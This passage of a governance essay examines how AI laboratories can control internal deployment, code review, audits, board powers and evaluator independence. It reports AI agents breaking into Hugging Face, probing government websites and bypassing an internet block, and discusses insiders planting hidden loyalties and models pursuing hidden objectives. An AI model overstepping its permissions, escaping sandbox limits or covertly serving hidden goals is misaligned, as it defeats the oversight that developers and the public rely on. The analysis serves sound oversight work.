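Most release checks apply to public launches. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and explains why this use can escape these checks. Customers who find a fault complain and may leave, so a company has commercial reasons to test a public product carefully. Those reasons are weaker when the users are its own staff. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, which gives researchers in a hurry a reason to do without them. Some staff use "helpful-only" versions that never refuse a request, which companies keep from the public because they would be easy to misuse.

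Internal use can also last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin at external release, so the law has largely failed to cover internal use too.

Internal use of an AI system rarely has a launch date. Suppose a team lets an agent read the training code in March, propose changes in May, and merge small ones into the company's main code in June. By August, the changes that count as small include edits to the script that trains the next model. Each step saved somebody an hour a day, but nobody decided to give an AI system control over its successor's training. A company could guard against this by treating every wider permission as a release, with a second person's approval and an expiry date.

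Stix and colleagues propose something close to this. Companies would test a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, before staff could use it. They would set levels of access according to need. One body would oversee decisions about internal use, and another would monitor that use day to day. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their account of companies' internal practices is partly speculative because so little is public. The incidents of 2026 have since strengthened concerns about internal use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that several of these incidents involved models that the developers hadn't released.

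Developers now apply some rules of their own, including OpenAI's requirements for safeguards and monitors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer built on its model Claude reads proposed changes to the company's code before they can merge. Bodkin and colleagues cite Google's chief executive as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it.

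Google's rule sounds the most like separation of duties, but whether it separates them depends on which engineer approves the change. If an engineer tells an agent what to write and then approves the result, one person has both made and approved the change, even though the agent wrote it. The rule separates duties only if it treats whoever directed the agent as the maker and requires someone else to approve.

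### Rules for someone who is trying to get round them

Review protects less well against deliberate misconduct than against honest mistakes, because an insider can look for the weakest check. If reviewers read 90% of all changes and mistakes are spread evenly, about 90% of the mistakes will be in changes they read. An insider who knows which 10% go unread can route every harmful change through that gap. The insider can also ask for the reviewer who approves fastest, or split one suspicious change into several that look routine.

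Spot checks and reviews by friendly colleagues may be enough to catch errors. To prevent abuse, the company has to require review on every route into the production environment, including the emergency one, and someone other than the author of a change has to choose the reviewer. The P-SSCRM, a set of controls for software suppliers, gives a simple example in *G.3.2 Separation of duties*. It denies contracted developers, however honest, the ability to move their own code into production.

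In the most serious version of the problem, insiders could give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly served one person or a small group while appearing to serve its users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Stix and colleagues mention a similar danger, in which an employee tampers with training in a way that carries over from each model to the next. Both works describe a possibility rather than an actual case. But the harm could be very large, and a company can't count on finding a hidden loyalty afterwards, because the model might behave well in all the usual tests.

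Ordinary approval chains are weak here because the insider may be senior. If the chief executive wants the change, a second signature from someone who reports to him adds little protection. The people who prepare the data, run the training and test the result would need to answer to different managers, and at least one of these people would need to answer to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Records would need to be kept where he can't alter them and outsiders can read them.

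This would be excessive for a change to a spelling correction tool. If a company demanded it for every change, staff would soon look for ways around it, and important changes would get no more attention than the rest.

### When an AI system writes the change

All of these rules assume that a person can read what another person has written. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more lines don't mean proportionally more useful work. Reviewers still have to read the extra code, though, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it.

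*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools within a year. The study used records of 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month, although only part of the increase can be attributed to AI. By the end, the firm was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-written.

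The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but roughly doubled their approvals without comment, which suggests that reviewers were already giving as much careful attention as they could.

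The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is weaker evidence that the missing human review was unnecessary, because He and colleagues couldn't measure security holes, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and did not assign the tools at random. The share of undone changes is an especially poor measure for an AI laboratory, since a faulty reward can stay in the training code for months without anyone wanting to undo it.

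Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. They call this suggestive of reduced attention. Each line does get less human attention, but that may be only because there is more code to review. The median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code, so the rate per line could have fallen by well over half even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before.

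Even the developer who submits a change may not know what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If he is typical, a change may receive a second person's approval when neither the developer nor the reviewer has read it.

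### Testing whether people still understand the work

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, are meant to test whether a team understands its own work. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to the way the company trains a model, and asks the people responsible to explain it, as in the oral examination at the end of a doctorate. The auditor grades the team's understanding, but a bad answer can also help the auditor find bad code.

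The auditors first spend about two weeks learning how the company works. They then watch changes as they are made and choose some for audit, some at random and others because there are signs that nobody has read them closely. They study the code, the results and the decision records before the team knows it has been chosen. The team gets only short notice of the audit meeting, so that it has little time to cram.

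The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but they can't have an AI system analyse it or supply answers. At least one person present must be able to answer in depth about the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons behind each decision. The team must also know the results well. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands, because hardly anyone could pass if that were required.

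An auditor reviewing the new reward for the coding model might ask why there are ten hidden tests, what happens if a program crashes halfway through, and who decided that the model's programs shouldn't be able to open the folder. If the researcher says that the agent set up the folder and she never looked at it, the team has a gap in an important part of the work and would probably fail the audit.

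After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its right to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier versions. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in place during the appeal. Individuals are not punished, for much the same reason that a blameless review protects an engineer who admits a mistake.

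The independence rules address the auditors' own interests. No one may audit work they contributed to or supervised. Auditors rotate so that no one examines the same team for years, and the review board watches for auditors who have become lenient or rely too heavily on AI. Bodkin and colleagues prefer outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose, but acknowledge that an outside firm may still be lenient with a laboratory that pays it or controls its access.

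The number of audits also matters. If a quarter of the company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have about a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent. Finding one failure does little to identify which other projects nobody understands.

Nobody has yet tried the procedure at a frontier laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues admit that the grading rules are immature, that few firms have the expertise, and that a secret project could escape the audits. Their two worked examples are fictional accounts that Claude generated and they edited. The procedure also doesn't prevent bad judgement, since a team can fully understand a poor decision and still pass. A malicious insider would pass easily because he knows exactly what his change does. The audits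 are best seen as a check on honest neglect, and a company would still need the stricter rules against abuse.

### Do two copies of one model count as two reviewers?

The strictest level of SLSA, the software security standard, asks for two trusted persons. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human and puts automation in a separate category, "trusted robot", so an AI model doesn't count as one of the two. The definition doesn't settle how much a second model helps, but it clearly helps somewhat. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they did any harm.

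That figure comes from looking back at bugs Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. It describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the estimate seems to apply mostly to Claude checking human work, where the author and the reviewer have different weaknesses. If Claude also writes the code, the reviewer may share the gap in knowledge that caused the bug, which is the shared cause problem from the earlier calculation.

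A fresh copy of a model may catch slips in another copy's work, such as a wrong variable name, because it starts without the long conversation that led to them. It is less likely to catch a mistaken plan that both copies would have chosen. If someone had given the model a hidden loyalty, both copies would have it, and the review would provide no protection against it.

A company can measure how often two copies of a model miss the same faults. Suppose it plants 200 known faults in code and asks each copy to find them, and each misses 40. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 8 faults. If they both miss 30, the second copy finds only 10 of the 40 faults the first missed, and the company should count it as much less than a full second reviewer. The company could run the same test with another developer's model, which would probably share fewer misses with the first, though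 models trained on much of the same internet data may still miss some of the same faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite a related proposal from Chan and others to direct an AI system to sabotage research and test whether the company's oversight detects it.

An engineer who can edit the instructions of both the writing agent and the reviewing agent can tell one to write a change and the other to approve it, even if the agents come from different companies. The reviewing agent's instructions therefore need the same protection that Grok's prompt needed, and the person who directs the writing agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

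An automated reviewer and a good set of tests may be enough for routine changes. But changes to rewards, training data, monitors or agents' permissions should have a human approver who can explain them without help, because a fault in any of these areas can affect every later model.

### What the controls cost in a race

Laboratories can object that separating duties takes time, and that a company that waits for second signatures may lose to one that doesn't. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because the company that wins may be the less careful one.

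Few of the burdens of human review have been measured. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, when they compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for size. Output still doubled, partly because the firm let more changes through without human review. Its reviewers' load had also doubled. To keep human review at 89% of changes in April 2026, they would have had to cover about 31% more changes than they did, and to keep written comments at the earlier share, they would have had to comment in 86% more reviews.

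A laboratory needn't require a second human review of every change. Suppose it merges 10,000 changes a week, of which 300 affect rewards, training data, monitoring or agents' permissions. Software would have to identify those 300 by which files they touch, since an author in a hurry will be tempted to call her own change routine. At 40 minutes each, the second reviews would take 200 hours a week, or about five full-time engineers. Their salaries would be a minor expense for a company with thousands of employees. The delays would be a bigger problem, particularly if 300 researchers each lose a day.

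Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot of 22 comprehension audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. At a company the size of Anthropic, 150 hours is less than 0.01% of the time employees work in three months. But the pilot wouldn't block anything. A binding audit that delayed a large release by two weeks would cost the company far more than the staff time, and managers would then start asking whether the auditors had been too strict.

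Faults also cause delays, such as Anthropic's freeze on training environments and OpenAI's training pause. A second signature might not have prevented either, since reviewers at both companies had seen warning signs and dismissed them. Still, a laboratory that counts the hours its staff spend waiting for approval should also count the days it loses to faults that an approver could have caught. It could use both figures, taken from its own logs, to drop reviews that never find anything and move those reviewers to the ones that do.

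## Internal audit and the board's power to stop a release

A rule that two people must approve every change to a reward achieves little if the second person signs without reading. At most large companies, internal auditors check whether staff follow such rules. They report to the board of directors, which can overrule the chief executive. The arrangement fails if nobody warns the directors, or if they can't or won't act on a warning.

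### The three lines model in a laboratory

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, recommends the three lines model for dividing up work on risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company might use it. The first line is the research and product teams, who build the models and manage the resulting risks. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which builds nothing itself and tests whether the other teams' controls work.

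The head of testing in the launch case is hard to classify. Her job is to challenge the launch, which would make her part of the risk staff. But if she reports to the head of research, and her colleagues treat her tests as one more step towards release, she works for the people she is supposed to challenge. Schuett notes that technical safety teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggests giving the role of challenger to a dedicated risk team.

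Internal audit reports to the board because most directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer, who runs the risk team, tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. In the launch case, the risk officer would report that the model was below the threshold. The auditor would report that the launch form showed 57% twice and that nobody had compared it with the raw results. An auditor who answered to the executive in charge of the launch might leave that out.

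Regulators began to recommend the model to banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. He found no good study of whether it reduces risk. His explanation, which he credits to one of OpenAI's language models, is that companies set it up in such different ways that researchers can't easily compare them.

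In research on internal audit alone, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of other units in the same company. But managers may feel safer after an audit whether or not the risk has fallen.

Critics of the model say that risk staff often sit too close to the people who make the money, and lack the expertise to challenge them. They also warn that having three lines can create a false sense of security, because each team may relax if it assumes that another is checking.

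### The case for auditors, and the objections

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that laboratories should set up internal audit teams. When he revised the paper in 2024, he could find no frontier developer that seemed to have one. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet did employ internal auditors, but according to his earlier paper, those teams often neglected the risks that AI poses to society.

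Much of Schuett's argument concerns safety tests. The people who build a model often also test it, and they may play down a worrying result, knowingly or not. Auditors could sit in on discussions of ambiguous results and challenge interpretations that look biased. They could ask why the company tests for some dangers and not others. They could also try to predict later test results from an early set, and if the predictions were badly wrong, the board would know to trust the scores less. He also wants auditors to check whether staff follow the company's safety framework in substance or only as a formality, and to give employees a contact outside management for raising concerns.

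Schuett acknowledges that audits cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit might have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by weeks or months while the company repeated the assessment. He also argues that rushing is expensive, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But this example covers only visible mistakes, because investors can't punish a flaw in a biology test that nobody outside the company has heard about.

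Managers may also win the auditors over. Schuett writes that every internal audit team struggles constantly to stay independent, because executives find informal ways to influence it. Paying auditors in shares would make it harder for them to stay independent, because they would then have the same financial interest in a launch as the head of testing.

Few people know both auditing and machine learning, and someone trained on company accounts may not notice that a model's biology test uses weak prompts. Schuett suggests hiring specialists in each field and training them in the other. The shortage seems the most serious of his objections in the short run, since an auditor who can't follow the work will trust the people who can.

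### Choices in setting up an audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines what internal auditors should review, who should employ them, how often they should conduct audits and what information they may access.

In an audit of the model, auditors check whether test results reflect what the model can really do and whether its filters hold under attack. In the launch case, they would ask why the company stopped after two runs and whether 60% is a sensible pass mark. This kind of audit examines the danger directly, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a launch, and goes out of date as soon as someone finds a better way around the filters. It also can't show whether a thief could copy the weights.

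Auditors of the system examine access rights, logs, monitoring and incident response. They would have a good chance of finding the untested script, and could also have found the filter that Anthropic left off for its contractors for almost a year. Much of this work resembles ordinary computer auditing, which makes it cheaper, and its findings stay valid for longer. But the board can learn from it only whether staff would notice an attack on the filters, not how often such attacks succeed.

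An audit of governance examines who decides and what they know when they decide. It is the cheapest kind of audit because it relies on interviews and documents, but that also makes it the easiest to satisfy on paper. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it failed to fix a known flaw that attackers then used to break in.

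In-house auditors know the company, and using them keeps sensitive information inside it. But outsiders may dismiss their findings because the company is auditing itself, and a safety researcher who moves into audit may have to judge controls that she designed last year. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share sensitive information with it, and a firm that also sells consultancy has a financial reason to keep the client happy.

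Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The drawback is that the company and the specialists may be unsure who is responsible for what, as may have happened between Anthropic and Irregular. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

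Auditors in most industries visit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss roughly three releases between visits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but every audit takes engineers and safety staff away from their work. Continuous automatic checks are much less disruptive. For example, a program could raise an alarm whenever the score on a launch form differs from the raw result, though someone would have to audit the program too.

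Auditors can respond to surprises with a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks. If they had begun one on the day OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' message board, they would have been finishing at about the time the agents broke into Hugging Face. Internal audit can find persistent weaknesses, such as the lack of a shared list of incidents, but it is too slow to replace an on-call engineer who is allowed to stop a run.

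The last decision is how much access to give auditors. Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share. Written procedures are more sensitive because they could help an attacker, and interviews and incident records can reveal where staff ignore the rules. Model weights and detailed logs are the most dangerous to leak. Auditors who see only policies can confirm that a rule exists but not whether anyone follows it, so Gomez and colleagues say these auditors should offer the board only limited assurance.

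A company can reduce the risk by letting auditors work in a secure room for a fixed time while software records what they open. Many audits also need less access than they might seem to. An auditor could settle most questions in the launch case from both test runs, the biologists' notes and the access logs, without needing the model's weights.

### What experts wanted in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 practices that AI laboratories might adopt. Fifty-one replied (55.4%), and 44 of them (86.3%) agreed that laboratories should have an internal audit team. Fewer answered the optional questions on a board risk committee, which 30 of 37 supported (81.1%), and a chief risk officer, which 30 of 38 supported (78.9%).

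Respondents supported almost every practice in the survey, so this backing is weaker than it looks. Average support across the 50 practices was 85.2%, and internal audit ranked 36th by strength of agreement. Respondents did not have to say which practices they would give up to fund others. The researchers also chose people known for their work on AI safety and governance, and suggested that future surveys include experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The survey is best read as a record of what a small field believed in the spring of 2023, when the laboratories, judging by public information, had none of the three.

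Companies have made the most progress on board committees since then. OpenAI has set one up for safety, and in September 2026 six companies promised one in the voluntary White House Accord. Progress on internal audit has been slower. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking how laboratories govern themselves or whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, although signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to make a board or similar body responsible for such checks.

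### Review boards in practice

Some organisations already have algorithm review boards, committees that approve or reject algorithms. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in 2023. Eight of them had such a board at their organisation. Four of the boards were in health care, two in finance, one in government and one in technology.

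Three of the eight boards, including the one at the technology organisation, had no decision-making power. The technology organisation's board consisted of volunteers who reviewed documentation, and it had not yet settled how to measure its own success. At the two finance organisations, staff served on the board as part of their jobs, every model went through review, and none went ahead without the board's agreement. A finance interviewee said that low-risk models could get approval almost at once, while complex ones took between two weeks and a month. In a hospital setting, the whole process could take more than a year.

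Almost none of the interviewees could say whether their board worked. Some counted reviews or approvals, and one measured success by the lack of public failures. By that measure, a board that did nothing would count as successful until a failure became public. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said that colleagues saw governance as losing the organisation money. One interviewee said that staff in this field are often among the first to lose their jobs because the company measures performance in code and efficiency, which they don't produce.

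Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and none of the boards is known to have dealt with a frontier model. The contrast between finance and technology is still useful. The finance boards had authority partly because they belonged to their organisations' existing systems for controlling risk, whereas a new ethics committee at a laboratory would start without such a system.

### Four tests of a body that can say no

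The definition of institutional control that Rosenbacke and colleagues use suggests four criteria for any body that is supposed to be able to stop a release. It needs information, so raw results and dissenting opinions have to reach its members before the decision, and not only through the people who want the launch. It needs authority, so that its refusal holds without anyone else's agreement. Its members need independence, which means they own no shares in the company and hold no job that the chief executive can take away. They also need resources, including time to read the evidence, staff who understand it, and money to order another test.

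The board of an ordinary start-up has little independence. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually get board seats and preferred shares with special rights in return for their money. The directors who fill these seats can dismiss managers and approve budgets, but their role is to protect an investment. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose unusual structures because of concerns about AI safety, but Fan and Nguyen consider those structures full of conflicts of interest too. They propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a law would also have to say who may sit on the committee, because otherwise investors could fill every seat.

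OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is strongest in its authority to stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the model was below the company's risk thresholds. The committee would belong to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and its chair would sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. This helps the committee's independence, though at the time all the other Foundation directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, sat on both boards.

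The committee's weak point seems to be its access to information. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the leaders in charge of OpenAI's response didn't know about the message board, so they couldn't have told the committee about it. Auditors with their own access to incident records would give the committee a second source. Outsiders can't easily judge the committee's resources, but directors with other jobs will need their own staff to question a long technical report in the days before a launch.

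Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent than OpenAI's committee but has less direct authority. Its members get no equity, and they elect most of the company's directors, but they don't approve releases. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, their main option would be to replace directors, which would probably take longer than the launch. The threat of replacement may still make directors more careful. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Like OpenAI's committee, the trustees depend heavily on what the company tells them.

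At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors can advise him but he can replace them. Meta's Oversight Board doesn't change this, because it reviews decisions about what people may post. Founder control can make it quick to stop a release. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company held back a model over safety and security. Nobody could have outvoted him if he ordered the delay, or forced him to order it if he didn't want to. He has the authority and resources to stop a release, but he is the least independent person in the company to judge whether it should be stopped.

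### Five days in November 2023

The clearest conflict between a laboratory's board and its chief executive came on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered their work. According to Fan and Nguyen, only one member of the management team knew of the dismissal in advance.

By the next day, the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back. On November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow him there. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Altman returned as chief executive on November 22 with a new board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

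The directors had complete legal authority, and most of them had no management job at OpenAI. But they had almost no support and, if their own explanation is right, too little information. A board can usually replace a chief executive it dismisses, but not 700 employees in a weekend, so the staff effectively had a veto. Many of them also had a financial interest in how the company did. Schuett thinks it is hard to say whether internal auditors would have changed anything. Auditors could at least have given the directors more evidence to show the staff than a single sentence about candour.

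The board may also have been wrong. A few directors who surprise everyone and explain very little are not obviously better judges than the people who do the work, and the employees rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. The dispute was over the chief executive, not a particular model. Even so, any director who now considers blocking a launch knows how the last confrontation ended. Staff would accept a six-week delay to one model more easily than the loss of their chief executive, which is a good reason to give boards the smaller power to delay a release and have them use it early.

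### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

A written promise to stop does little to constrain a company that can easily change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

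A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But pausing had wide support when it was hypothetical. In the 2023 survey, 47 of 51 experts agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues found somewhat weaker support among respondents from laboratories, but the difference could be due to chance.

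Under the new condition, people with shares in the company must also judge whether Anthropic's lead is "significant", which is at least as easy to argue either way as a score of 57% or 63%. Schuett had warned that because a pause is so expensive, staff would have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards were good enough. Anthropic changed the rule openly, which is better than quietly distorting a finding, because outsiders can see the change and object.

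In the version of the policy Schuett described, the board had to approve any update. If that was still true in February, the directors could have kept the pledge and chose not to. Electing directors independently doesn't guarantee that they will resist management, and these directors may have found the argument about competitors convincing.

Anthropic later stopped work several times without the pledge. It froze changes to its training environments in April. After the summer's incidents, it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on alignment and security. These stops were limited, and most of the business carried on. They don't show what the company would do if safety required a long halt to its best model while a competitor caught up.

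### Who stopped OpenAI?

OpenAI halted more work than any other laboratory in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest run. In September it announced a much wider pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

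The shelved release is the best evidence that internal control can work. OpenAI's own testers found the fault before the public had the model, and the company acted on it even though a successor to its flagship would presumably have brought in money. This is roughly what ought to happen in the launch case. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though some of its testers felt something was off.

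Reports differ on what prompted the wider pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. On this account, the company noticed a fault of its own and responded strongly. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. It reported that the pause began hours after the company disclosed those incidents, which would make the pause look more like a reaction to embarrassment.

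OpenAI was under a lot of pressure by then. A US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the industry for weeks. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors, who would probably dislike another break-in more than a delayed model. OpenAI could have made the same decisions that autumn even if it cared only about its valuation.

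An internal control can be real even if it depends partly on outside pressure. Bank auditors have influence partly because a regulator may read their reports, and the safety staff at OpenAI probably found it easier to win arguments after July than before. The test is whether the company would also stop if nobody outside knew about the problem. Suppose a laboratory finds ten serious faults in a year, five of which become public, and it stops work for four of the public ones but only one of the others. Unless the public faults were much worse, most of the control is coming from outside. Internal auditors could make this comparison from the company's records, but outsiders can't, because they never hear about most of the private cases and a laboratory is more likely to announce stopping than carrying on.

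OpenAI's pauses show that the company can stop itself when its leaders want to. They are much weaker evidence that its board could stop a release those leaders wanted, since the reports describe the decisions as the company's and don't show the safety committee overruling anyone. The committee may have insisted in private, or management may have acted first because it expected the committee to object. OpenAI could clear up some of this by publishing each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed or refused, and how often management had recommended going ahead.

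## Independence of outside auditors and evaluators

An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could report how often the safety committee has overruled management. But if OpenAI had chosen and paid the evaluator and removed unfavorable passages from the report, a reassuring conclusion would give the public little more reason for confidence than the company's own assurances.

### Five questions to ask about an evaluator

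People often call evaluators independent simply because they don't work for the company they examine. Five questions give a better idea of how independent they really are:

1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the evaluator see?
4. Who controls what the evaluator publishes?
5. What future work or jobs does the evaluator hope for?

Suppose the company in the launch case asks an outside biologist to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company can choose someone known to think such fears are exaggerated, and get the answer it wants from an honest person. If it pays her a fixed fee, she earns the same whatever she finds, but she may still want the contract for the next model or hope for a job at the company, which could be worth far more than any fee. If it shows her only the first test run, she will judge the 57% correctly without knowing about the 63%.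 If it can hold back her report until after the launch, a correct warning will come too late to affect the decision.

Good answers to four of the questions don't make up for a very bad answer to the fifth. For example, an evaluator who is unpaid and free to speak is still useless if she can't see the results.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors' success can depend heavily on their access to a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it. Because only one team had restricted access, the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

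Readers can answer the five questions only if the evaluator's report includes the relevant facts. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes a standard set of disclosures covering who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed their work.

### Audits and open-ended evaluations

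An audit compares what a company does with a written standard. In the launch case, an auditor would check whether the company followed its 60% rule. An open-ended evaluation starts from the danger, so the evaluator might ignore the 60% rule and test whether the model helps novices do better at a harmless laboratory task. OpenAI uses the term "open-ended testing" for work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a model's abilities.

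Much of what people call AI auditing is evaluation, because there are few standards to audit against. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a partial one, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations and which METR's own staff helped to write. A standard of this kind governs the conditions evaluators work under but doesn't define how much help from a model to a novice is too much.

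An auditor has less discretion than an evaluator, so a conflict of interest can affect the result less. But an auditor may have to pass a company that meets a lenient standard, while an evaluator can find a danger that no rule covers. The evaluator also chooses the question, the prompts and when to stop, and any of these choices could favour the client without anyone being able to call it wrong.

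Some reviews fall between the two, because the outsider tests an argument the company has made. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it.

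Experts favored outside audits before anyone had tried them on this scale. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. Three stood out: third-party audits before release, risk assessments before release, and incident reporting. More than 60% of the experts agreed with each of these in all four areas of risk in the survey, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination. These are opinions about what would work, and they concern audits before release. Such an audit might never have covered a company's internal tests, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened.

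### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement with the regulator's permission. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a treatment group and left the rest under the old system for comparison.

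The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each plant in the treatment group, so plants could no longer choose their own auditors. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. A separate team remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the second team's.

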